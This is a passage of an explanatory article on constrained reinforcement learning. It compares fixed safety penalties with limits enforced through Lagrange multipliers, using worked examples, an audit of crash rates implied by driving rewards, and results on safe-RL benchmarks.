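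Jiang and colleagues tested the method on an 8 × 8 grid. A simulated robot earned 100 for reaching a goal, lost 1 per step, and incurred a cost of 1 to 1.5 for each pit it crossed, with a limit of 2 on the expected cost. Their two learners met the limit after about 1,000 episodes, while a competing method earned more reward but incurred more than twice the permitted cost. Both learners lowered the penalty coefficient λ by 5% whenever recent runs had all stayed within the limit, and one also screened its actions against a cost estimate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a fixed penalty. The researchers acknowledge that λ may need tuning for each environment.

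Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put a graded penalty in the training loss instead of the reward. Below the limit, the penalty becomes a small bonus that levels off, encouraging the policy to stay some distance from the limit. They compared their method with other methods, including Lagrangian ones, on three families of simulated tasks. It had the lowest violations in two families and came close to the best in the third, with a different bonus setting for each family.

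According to their theorem, any coefficient at or above the largest Lagrange multiplier gives the constrained solution, under a standard condition on the problem. This holds for a one-sided linear penalty, but only approximately for theirs. In the plant with a target of 10, a limit of 6 and a multiplier of 8, their penalty with a coefficient of 10 and a bonus that levels off at 5 puts x at about 5.9, because the bonus for moving just below the limit outweighs the lost performance. The error is small and leaves x on the safe side of the limit.

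### What a single reward can express

The case for penalties relies on a more general idea, Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives five conditions that a person's preferences must meet for this to be true. These preferences are between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. The first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility.

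- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which of them the person prefers.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
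- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

A person's preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a reward and a discount factor for each step that together rank every lottery as the person does.

Continuity is the condition most open to dispute for safety. Suppose a car can either stay parked or take a trip that ends in a safe arrival or a crash. Continuity requires that at some probability of a crash, perhaps one in ten million, the trip is exactly as good as staying parked. Someone who would refuse the trip at any probability above zero violates this condition, and no finite penalty can represent that refusal. But anyone who lets a car onto the road has accepted some probability of a crash, so continuity is a reasonable assumption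 for most everyday risks.

Bowling and colleagues show that limits on expected cost can violate both independence and continuity. For the delivery robot, always taking the slow route is better than always taking the fast one, which breaks the limit of 25. But taking the fast route on a quarter of trips and the slow route on the rest has an average cost of exactly 25, which is allowed, and earns 12.5 more than always taking the slow route. This violates independence, under which mixing both options with the same share of slow trips should preserve their order. Continuity fails because adding even a few more fast trips to the mixture makes it worse than never taking the fast route.

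This can be seen as a defect of rewards or of limits. A defender of penalties can fairly ask why a collision should carry no penalty while the average is at 25 but be intolerable once it reaches 25.1. The objection is good when someone picked 25 for convenience, but weaker when a regulator or a contract sets the limit, because the designer's goal then does change at that number.

Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward can encode only goals whose parts can all be compared on a common scale. A designer who can't say how many minutes of delay equal one injury doesn't have such a goal yet, even if they write down a coefficient.

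Some tasks also cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action, as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves. Suppose a warehouse robot may keep to the left or to the right, as long as it does the same in every aisle. If keeping left everywhere and keeping right everywhere both earn the highest possible reward, then either side is optimal in each aisle, so switching sides between aisles is optimal too. The remedy is to add the robot's earlier choice to the state, much as Jiang and colleagues add the accumulated cost.

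### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers often add terms to a reward to speed up learning, and these terms can accidentally change the goal. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give an example from chess. The true reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and the designer adds 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. A program that takes the queen, both bishops and all eight pawns and then draws scores 1.7, more than the 1 it would score for winning without captures.

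Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a run of T steps, the added terms sum to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

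Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts in the same state gets this same adjustment, so the best policy doesn't change.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. It can get there in two steps along a ledge or in three steps through a corridor. The ledge route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the corridor route is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The designer worries about the ledge and gives it a potential of −20, with 0 everywhere else.

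| Step on the ledge route | Reward | Shaping term | Discount | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to ledge | 0 | 0.9 × (−20) − 0 = −18 | 1 | −18 |
| Ledge to goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − (−20) = 20 | 0.9 | 27 |
| Whole route | | | | 9 |

The robot loses 18 when it steps onto the ledge and gets it all back when it steps off, so the ledge route is still worth 9 and still the best. A potential of −20,000 would give the same result.

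Shaping of this kind therefore cannot encode a safety requirement. If the most rewarding behaviour is unsafe, a safety term has to make some other behaviour the best, and a potential cannot do that. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the initial estimates of how good each action is. A potential can still make training safer, since a learner that starts with a low estimate of the ledge's value may try it less often, but enough experience will correct that estimate.

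An ordinary penalty for stepping onto the ledge works if it is large enough. With a penalty of 0.5, the ledge route is worth 8.5 and is still the best, but with a penalty of 5 it is worth 4 and the robot takes the corridor. The threshold is 0.9, the difference in value between the two routes before the penalty. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse that any added term that is not a potential difference may lead to a worse policy by the original reward, unless the designer knows more about the task. A safety penalty has to make the robot choose a route that is worse by the original reward, so the designer loses the guarantee that the best policy will stay the same. The designer must also get the size of the penalty right and check that the robot cannot avoid the penalty without avoiding the danger.

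Designers can also create such a penalty by mistake. If the episode ends when the robot falls off the ledge, the final state must have a potential of zero for the terms to cancel. Leaving it at −20 adds a real penalty for falling, because no later step cancels the deduction. The designer may have wanted this penalty, but its size then needs the same scrutiny as any other penalty.

### The crash rates implied by driving rewards

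In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked how well researchers had sized such penalties. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of the rewards closely. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included shaping terms, which guide the car towards habits such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These terms can work against safety. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

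Knox and colleagues had enough information to score whole trips under nine of the ten rewards. They first compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score. This happens easily when a reward gives points for progress. If a full trip earns 100 points and a collision subtracts 10, a crash at the halfway point scores 40 and staying parked scores 0.

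Their second test uses the continuity condition to find the crash rate that each reward would accept. It looks for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score G:

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked).

At this indifference point the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself happens halfway through a trip. The distance per collision is therefore

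(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

Suppose a trip is 10 km long and scores 100 if it succeeds, −900 if it ends in a crash and 0 if the car stays parked. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected score when 90% of trips succeed, which means nine successful trips for each crash, or one crash every 95 km. Any policy that crashes less often than this scores better than staying parked, even though the penalty for a crash is nine times the reward for a successful trip. To demand a million kilometres per collision, the designer would have to score a crash at about −10 million.

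Knox and colleagues compared the results with estimates for human drivers in the United States. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The figure for drunk teenagers is rough, because the researchers multiplied that age group's crash rate by 37 to allow for alcohol. One of the nine rewards was also for a racing game, but neither point makes much difference to a gap of that size.

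Researchers might answer that they kept the penalties low on purpose. An untrained car crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is very large, the car may correctly learn that staying still is its best option and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest either starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the designer should decide how bad a collision is separately from what helps the car learn.

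The audit exposes serious problems with the coefficients, but it also supports having them, because anyone can turn a written penalty into an implied crash rate with a few lines of arithmetic and object to it. The researchers had chosen these numbers for another purpose. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. A coefficient chosen this way depends on the training algorithm and training time, and it need not reflect anyone's view of acceptable risk.

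Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every reward term in money, so that the terms add up without arbitrary weights. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60. Some quantities are harder to convert, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes late. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that work on autonomous driving still paid too little attention to reward design.

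### Penalties for policies that act at random

Many training algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, so that the learner keeps trying different actions. A coefficient called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied how this bonus affects a safety penalty. A large enough finite penalty for failure is exact without the bonus, but no finite penalty is exact once the bonus is added, because the best policy then gives every action some probability, including the dangerous ones.

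An action is fatal if failure is avoidable before it and unavoidable afterwards. For any temperature and any tolerance δ above zero, a large enough penalty provably ensures that the best policy chooses each fatal action with probability at most δ. If the penalty is high enough, the most probable action in each state is also safe, so a designer can train with randomness and then deploy a controller that always takes the most probable action.

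The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and deterministic dynamics, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also concerns the optimal policy, which training may not find. A small δ may still be too large, because it applies to each choice separately. A robot with a 1% chance of stepping off a cliff at each step along the edge has a 63% chance of falling within 100 steps.

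The penalty must also grow with the temperature. Suppose a state has one safe and one fatal action. With the entropy bonus, the probability of the fatal action is 1/(1 + e^(D/α)), where D is the difference in value between the two actions and α is the temperature. To bring this down to 1%, D must be about 4.6 times the temperature. If the designer doubles the temperature and leaves D unchanged, the probability rises to about 9%.

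The required penalty is even larger when failure comes some time after the fatal action, because a penalty applied only at failure is discounted for every step in between. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty must be about 8 times as large for a failure 20 steps later as for an immediate one, and nearly 200 times as large for a failure 50 steps later. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make neural network training unstable. Designers can reduce the required penalty by penalising earlier signs of danger.

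The entropy bonus also tends to keep a policy away from danger, because states close to danger have fewer safe actions and a policy that avoids failure can collect less entropy there. Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot without disturbances, then added random noise to their actions. Policies trained at higher temperatures avoided failure under stronger noise. The hopper also moved more slowly, and in some cases it learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

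### When a violation shrinks the other penalties

Some designers combine penalties with a rule that ends, or may end, the episode when the system breaks a limit. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this combination. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm under lunar gravity, using a method called Constraints as Terminations. At each step, the method computes a termination probability δ from the worst current violation and multiplies that step's reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. They capped δ at 25% for soft constraints, while any violation of a hard constraint, such as a fall or a collision with the robot's body, could raise it to 1.

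The factor 1 − δ applies to penalties as well as to rewards. If the reward is a task term r⁺ minus a penalty λψ for, say, power use, the robot receives

(1 − δ)r⁺ − (1 − δ)λψ.

Breaking a limit therefore reduces the penalty on power use, and at δ = 1 the penalty disappears. This makes the penalty weakest when the robot is behaving worst because, as Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out, the forceful movements that break a torque or speed limit also tend to use a lot of power.

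Breaking the limit lowers the robot's reward when the total is positive and raises it when the total is negative. If the task term is 5 and the power penalty is 2, the robot receives 3 without a violation, 2.25 at δ = 0.25 and 0 at δ = 1. If the task term is 2 and the penalty is 5, it receives −3 without a violation, −2.25 at δ = 0.25 and 0 at δ = 1, so the worst violation gives the highest reward. If later rewards would also be negative, ending them is a further gain. Negative totals are most likely early in training, when a robot performs its task badly and moves wastefully.

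Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid the problem by making every term zero or positive, so a violation can only reduce the total. They replace the penalty on power with a reward of exp(−ψ/μ), which is 1 when the robot uses no power and falls towards 0 as it uses more. The parameter μ sets how quickly it falls. But the factor 1 − δ still shrinks the reward for saving power during a violation, and at δ = 1 the robot again scores the same however much power it uses. The method also takes δ from the worst violation alone, so breaking three limits reduces the reward no more than breaking only the worst of them. A designer who needs the robot to limit the damage after a serious violation has to keep some graded penalty outside the multiplication.

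## The case for setting a limit and letting training find the price

Choosing a penalty coefficient by hand is hard, as the crash rates implied by published driving rewards showed. A designer who knows what level is acceptable can instead set it as a limit and let training find the coefficient. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this should be the default in deep learning whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. They object to the common practice of adding a requirement to the training loss with a fixed weight, though they accept penalties for preferences.

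Proponents of setting a limit make three arguments against fixed penalty weights. First, for some problems, no fixed weight gives the constrained solution. Second, where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Third, a weight doesn't specify how much unsafe behavior is acceptable, so nobody can use it to check whether the finished model is safe enough.

### A problem no fixed weight can solve

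The first argument uses a small example in which we minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit, say 0.6. The cosine falls as x grows, so the best permitted x is the largest one, about 0.64, where the sine is exactly 0.6 and the cosine is 0.8.

The fixed-weight version minimises cos(x) + c·sin(x). For any c, this curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at an end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is far below the limit but the cosine is the worst possible. At c = 1, both ends are minima. The Lagrange multiplier at the constrained solution is 0.75, but using it as the weight gives π/2 again.

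The failure depends on penalising the sine below the limit as well as above it. A one-sided linear penalty, which applies only to the excess over 0.6, solves the problem if its coefficient is above 2. At a coefficient of exactly 2, the penalty at π/2 is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which equals the cosine at the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism, so their example is an argument against weighted sums, not against the exact penalties of optimisation theory.

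### Searching for a coefficient

The second argument concerns problems where a good penalty coefficient exists but nobody knows it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits with at most half of its weights active. They searched for the coefficient by bisection, starting from 0.001, which left 84.5% of the weights active, and 1, which left 25.3%. The search took seven complete training runs and ended at a coefficient of 0.221, with 50.5% active. This is slightly over the limit, but within the one percentage point they had decided in advance to accept.

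In a second experiment, a simple classifier had to give one of two classes an average predicted probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 values, from 0 to 100, as fixed penalty coefficients, then tried the same values as dual step sizes, which set how quickly a Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier.

| Value tried | Class probability with this value as coefficient | Class probability with this value as dual step size |
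|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.96% | 59.56% |
| 0.00215 | 49.96% | 69.96% |
| 0.1 | 50.17% | 70.00% |
| 1 | 54.24% | 70.00% |
| 2.15 | 74.98% | 70.00% |
| 100 | 99.50% | 70.00% |

Fifteen of the 20 step sizes brought the probability within 0.1 percentage points of 70%, while none of the 20 coefficients came within four points. The Lagrangian method was 84% accurate at the limit, compared with 74% for the nearest coefficient that met the limit.

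This comparison fairly shows how much error each setting tolerates, but it does not rule out a coefficient that works. Nearly all the successful runs ended with a multiplier of 1.83, which lies between 1 and 2.15, two of the coefficients tried. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well find a working coefficient there. A designer would still have to know where to search, and the right range depends on the model, the data and the units of the loss.

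The third argument is that limits make it easier to hold people accountable for relaxing a requirement. A reviewer can see and dispute a change in a limit from 0 to 5, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient looks like routine tuning even though it also relaxes the requirement. Anyone can also compare a limit directly with the measured result, but converting a collision penalty into an implied crash rate takes a calculation that someone has to think of doing.

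### The update, step by step

A Lagrangian method for reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy for some episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the average cost per episode and subtract the limit.
3. Multiply the difference by the dual step size and add the result to the multiplier λ. If λ would fall below zero, set it to zero.
4. Adjust the policy to earn more of the penalised reward, r − λc.

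If the limit is 25, the average cost is 40 and the step size is 0.01, λ rises by 0.15. With a step size of zero, λ never changes, so the penalty is fixed. The extra arithmetic takes little time. Ramirez and colleagues measured 5.2% more training time in one experiment and 1.6% more in another.

The plant with a target of 10 and a limit of 6 shows how training sets λ. Suppose the controller finds the best x for each λ, x = 10 − λ/2, before the next update.

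| Round | λ with step size 1 | x | λ with step size 3 | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 6.5 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 7.5 | 6.25 |

Both sequences approach the correct multiplier, 8. With the smaller step size, x is over the limit in every round, while with the larger one it drops below the limit and then comes back up. A step size of 4 would make λ jump between 0 and 16 forever.

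### Why the multiplier swings, and how to damp it

Real training is less stable, because step 4 changes the policy only slightly. λ keeps rising as long as the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling. λ is therefore at its peak when the cost reaches the limit, and the policy continues to become more cautious. The cost falls well below the limit, λ gradually falls, and the cycle starts again.

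Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. A standard industrial feedback controller, known as PID, responds to an error with the sum of three terms, proportional to the error's present size, its accumulated total (the integral) and its rate of change (the derivative). The ordinary multiplier uses only the integral term, and controllers of that kind are prone to this swing, with the response a quarter of a cycle behind the error.

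The mathematics is that of a weight on a spring. Let the plant's x move gradually downhill on its penalised objective while λ rises at α times the excess:

x′ = −2(x − 10) − λ

λ′ = α(x − 6)

Here a prime marks a rate of change. Differentiating the first line and substituting the second gives

x″ + 2x′ + α(x − 6) = 0.

The last term is the spring, which pulls x towards the limit. The middle term is friction, and its coefficient of 2 comes from the curvature of (x − 10)². Raising α to enforce the limit sooner stiffens the spring without adding friction. With α = 25 and λ starting at 0, x falls from 10 to about 3.9, then climbs back over the limit to about 7.1. The multiplier peaks near 22, almost three times its correct value. If the objective were linear, there would be no friction and the swings would never die out.

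Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, so that λ also responds to the current excess. In the equation for λ′ this appears as βx′, and the motion becomes

x″ + (2 + β)x′ + α(x − 6) = 0.

The new term acts only as damping. With β = 8 and the same start, x settles at 6 without crossing it, and λ peaks at about 10. In a simulated task for a four-legged robot, the ordinary multiplier and the cost oscillated throughout training, and PID control of the multiplier damped both. The derivative term lets λ respond to where the cost is heading, but Stooke and colleagues warn that it may also cause instability.

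The cosine example also lacks friction. Its curvature at the solution is −1.25, so plain multiplier updates produce growing swings and never settle. A proportional term can outweigh the negative curvature if β is above about 2. Ramirez and colleagues used a strong proportional term and reached the constrained solution at every level they tried, although no fixed weight can reach it.

Damping adds more settings to tune, and later tests of it have been less favorable than the first. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that, even after extensive tuning on several tasks, the PID version showed no significant difference from an ordinary Lagrangian method.

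### Two policies and an even mix

Even with a perfectly damped multiplier, there may be no single policy for training to converge to. Suppose policy A has reward 0 and cost 0, policy B has reward 1 and cost 1, and the average cost must not exceed 0.5. If the system uses B a fraction p of the time, its average reward and average cost are both p, so the best permitted choice is p = 0.5, an even mix of the two policies.

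With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the Lagrangian is p − λ(p − 0.5). Its maximum over p is an upper bound on the reward any permitted policy can earn.

| λ | Best policy at this price | Average cost | Ceiling on permitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | B | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Any mix | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 1 |

The lowest ceiling is 0.5, at λ = 1. The even mix also earns 0.5, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest ceiling and the best permitted reward, is zero. But the correct λ does not identify the correct policy, because every mix ties at λ = 1, as the delivery robot's two routes did. The tie includes B alone, which has twice the permitted cost.

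*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for constrained Markov decision processes, provided the class of policies is broad enough. The result holds approximately for policies with sufficiently rich parameters, such as large neural networks. This is surprising because reward and cost depend on a policy's parameters in complicated ways, but a change of variables described by Kushwaha and colleagues helps explain it. They replace the policy with the discounted share of time the system spends taking each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so the problem becomes a linear program, which has no duality gap when a solution exists.

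The cosine example has a gap between the best bound from any price, 0.4, and the true optimum, 0.8, because it allows only one value of x. If the solver could choose x at random, taking π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the average sine would be 0.6 and the average cosine 0.4, which would close the gap. Prices work so well in reinforcement learning because policies can be mixed in this way and the limit applies only to the mixture's average.

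The theorem's result also does not always hold when the policy must satisfy its limit under a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs such a case in which the duality gap is not zero. The gap shrinks to zero when the range shrinks to a single environment.

### Keeping the multiplier running

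*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows how a tie like the one between A and B affects training. In its example, a patrolling robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it can move to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal, but no pair of prices makes this the only optimal behaviour. With low prices, the robot spends as much time as possible at the base. With a higher price on one region, it stays in that region for good. At the exact threshold prices, every policy ties.

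Suppose training chooses between A and B, with λ starting at 0 and a step size of 0.6. Policy B is best for the first four rounds, while λ rises by 0.3 each round to 1.2. Then A is best, λ drops to 0.9, B is best again, and the two keep alternating. The average cost over 100 rounds is 0.52, and it approaches 0.5 as training continues. But an engineer who stops training and ships the latest policy gets either A, which earns nothing, or B, which breaks the limit.

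Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by continuing to update the multiplier, λ, after training. During training, the policy receives λ as an extra input and learns the best behaviour for every value. In operation, the system updates λ from the costs it measures, and λ determines which behaviour the policy uses. In effect, λ is a running total of how far the system has fallen short of each requirement. Under their assumptions, including that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1. The reward comes within a fixed distance of the best possible, and that distance shrinks with the step size.

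They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. An ordinary Lagrangian method also alternates between behaviours, but more slowly, because it has to relearn the other behaviour each time. On the two-region problem, its multiplier crossed the threshold about 8,000 training rounds before the policy switched, while the shortfall kept growing.

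This guarantee suits requirements about time averages, such as patrol coverage, wear or energy use. It does little to protect someone standing next to the robot during a B phase. The system must also be able to measure its own costs in operation, which is easy in a simulator but may be hard in the field.

A one-sided penalty on the average cost would also select the even mix. If the trainer subtracts k times the excess of the average over 0.5, any k above 1 makes p = 0.5 the unique best answer. But the trainer must calculate the average before applying the penalty, so the penalty can't be assigned step by step, as a standard reward function requires.

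### Two early algorithms and a benchmark

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy along the way to stay near the limit, as well as the final one. Their algorithm, CPO, allows the policy to change only slightly in each update. Among those small changes, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. They prove that the true cost of the new policy is at most

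d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where d is the limit, δ is the permitted size of the change, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost.

The bound holds, but it is loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 140. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably stays within the limit, but they judged its steps too small to be practical.

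Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) used a Lagrangian method in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, RCPO, trains on the penalised reward r − λc and updates λ much more slowly than the policy. They prove that it converges to a policy within the limit if, among other conditions, reducing the cost step by step can never get stuck at a point that still breaks the limit. Updating λ slowly helps the proof, but as Stooke and colleagues point out, it also means that many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

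Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots whose average torque had to stay below 25%. It met the limit on three and exceeded it by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on the others. The fixed coefficients they tried did not transfer between robots. A coefficient of 0.1 reduced torque to 13.6% on one walking robot but left it at 32.8% on a swimming robot. However, they tried only four coefficients, with none between 0.00001 and 0.1, so the comparison favors RCPO, which adapts its coefficient. With no penalty, the same walking robot also met the limit, with 24.6% torque and a reward of 3,364. With RCPO, it used 25.2% torque and got a reward of 592.

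OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms, in 2019. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes robots called Point, Car and Doggo that move across a plane towards a goal while avoiding unsafe areas. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO in the comparison released with Safety Gym. Researchers now use Safety Gymnasium, a maintained and extended version.

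### Recent results with a cost limit of 25

In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) compared 12 algorithms on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with average cost limited to 25 per episode. Their own method keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a penalty only while the policy is over the limit. They adjust the penalty to how steeply the cost responds to changes in the policy, because a push big enough to bring the policy back under the limit when the cost responds weakly would overshoot when it responds strongly.

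CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks. An ordinary Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, exceeded it on four, by 0.5 to 5.5. The PID version also exceeded it on four and did poorly on the navigation tasks, with a return of 6.2 on Car Goal compared with CSPO's 27.1. But on a running task called HalfCheetah, the PID version stayed within the limit and had a return of 2,798, compared with CSPO's 2,008. The damping evidently works on some tasks and with some settings, but that doesn't mean it will work on others.

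These are final averages, and the policies often broke the limit during training. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) had noted in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* that a Lagrangian method does not guarantee the safety of these intermediate policies, because λ may be too low during training even when its final value is right. Belouadah and colleagues found that on three of the running tasks, CSPO needed between 2.3 and 7.5 training epochs on average to bring the cost back within the limit, and that it took longest where the cost was most sensitive. In a simulator, those epochs use only computing time, but on a physical robot each would consist of real episodes with too many collisions.

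As in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, some episodes can be much worse than the average. *Saute RL* reports the following costs per episode during training on a Car Goal task.

| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| Ordinary Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

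PID control lowered the mean cost but raised the 99th percentile. Sauté adds the remaining cost allowance to the state and aims to keep every run within that allowance. Its task reward was only slightly lower, at 2.81 compared with 2.91 for the Lagrangian methods. On this task at least, the high-cost episodes resulted from limiting the average cost and were not required by the task.

### When the permitted cost is zero

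No average rate of collisions with people is acceptable, so a designer may want to set the limit at zero. Lagrangian methods handle this badly. Since no policy can have a cost below zero, λ can never fall, and it stops rising only if the cost reaches exactly zero. A policy that acts partly at random seldom achieves zero cost, so λ keeps rising, as it did in the Brussels house.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the limit to zero for ten existing algorithms and compared them with their own. Each update in their algorithm targets 75% of the largest cost reduction available in one small step and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. CPO, by contrast, ignores the reward until its policy is back within the limit. Wagner and colleagues measured the share of episodes without violations and a "safe reward", in which any episode with a violation scores zero. The table gives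 the safe reward first and the share of episodes without violations second. TRPO is another standard training algorithm.

| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO with multiplier | TRPO with multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5, 99% | 7.5, 86% | 11, 81% | 0.96, 99% |
| Point Goal | 1.6, 68% | 1.3, 47% | 0.09, 79% | −1.3, 86% |
| Car Goal | 1.4, 66% | 1.2, 45% | 0.23, 75% | −0.73, 82% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48, 98% | 18, 57% | 1.3, 33% | −3.8, 99% |

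The multiplier methods were unsafe, nearly useless or both on most of these tasks. CPO was safer, but largely because it barely performed the tasks. SB-TRPO offers a better compromise, yet a third of its Car Goal episodes still contained a violation. On the harder tasks, no method came close to avoiding all violations. Wagner and colleagues partly attribute this to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, which affect every method, and they recommend adding safeguards when the policy is deployed.

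Relaxing the limit does not solve the problem. When Wagner and colleagues raised it to 15, the existing algorithms used the extra allowance. They became much less safe on the easier tasks for little extra reward, and clearly less safe on the harder ones for a modest gain. Wagner and colleagues object that researchers treat a positive limit as another setting to tune. This weakens the accountability argument. A limit of 25 is easy to check, but if it was chosen because the benchmark's users have always used it, checking it does not establish whether 25 collisions are acceptable.

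### Five objections and the replies

Ramirez and colleagues raise five objections to their own position. One is that a penalty may describe the problem better, because many quantities are preferences with no natural threshold. They agree, and would use penalties for those quantities. The designer therefore has to decide whether a quantity has a natural threshold before choosing an algorithm.

Another argument for fixed penalties is that they are practical, since they fit standard training software and need no multiplier. But a Lagrangian method uses nearly the same software and adds little work to a single run that goes well. If the run oscillates, someone has to add damping and tune it.

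A related objection is that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough. Ramirez and colleagues answer that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. They are right in principle, but the trained controller also has to meet the limit. In the Brussels house, the RL controllers with a fixed penalty came closer to meeting it than the constrained ones did.

Proponents of constrained training concede that it is hard. It works from noisy estimates, its loss has many local optima, and it may fail to converge. They reply that training with a fixed penalty involves the same noise and the same loss, and moves the remaining difficulty into choosing the coefficient. This is mostly persuasive, but a fixed penalty gives the policy a constant target, whereas a changing multiplier can create oscillations.

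The last objection is that a model may meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties generalise no better, and they acknowledge that few methods tackle the problem directly. Their reply successfully defends constraints against penalties. But the multiplier usually stops changing when training ends, and after that nothing in the trained policy checks whether it meets the limit.

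## The case for enforcing limits outside the learned controller

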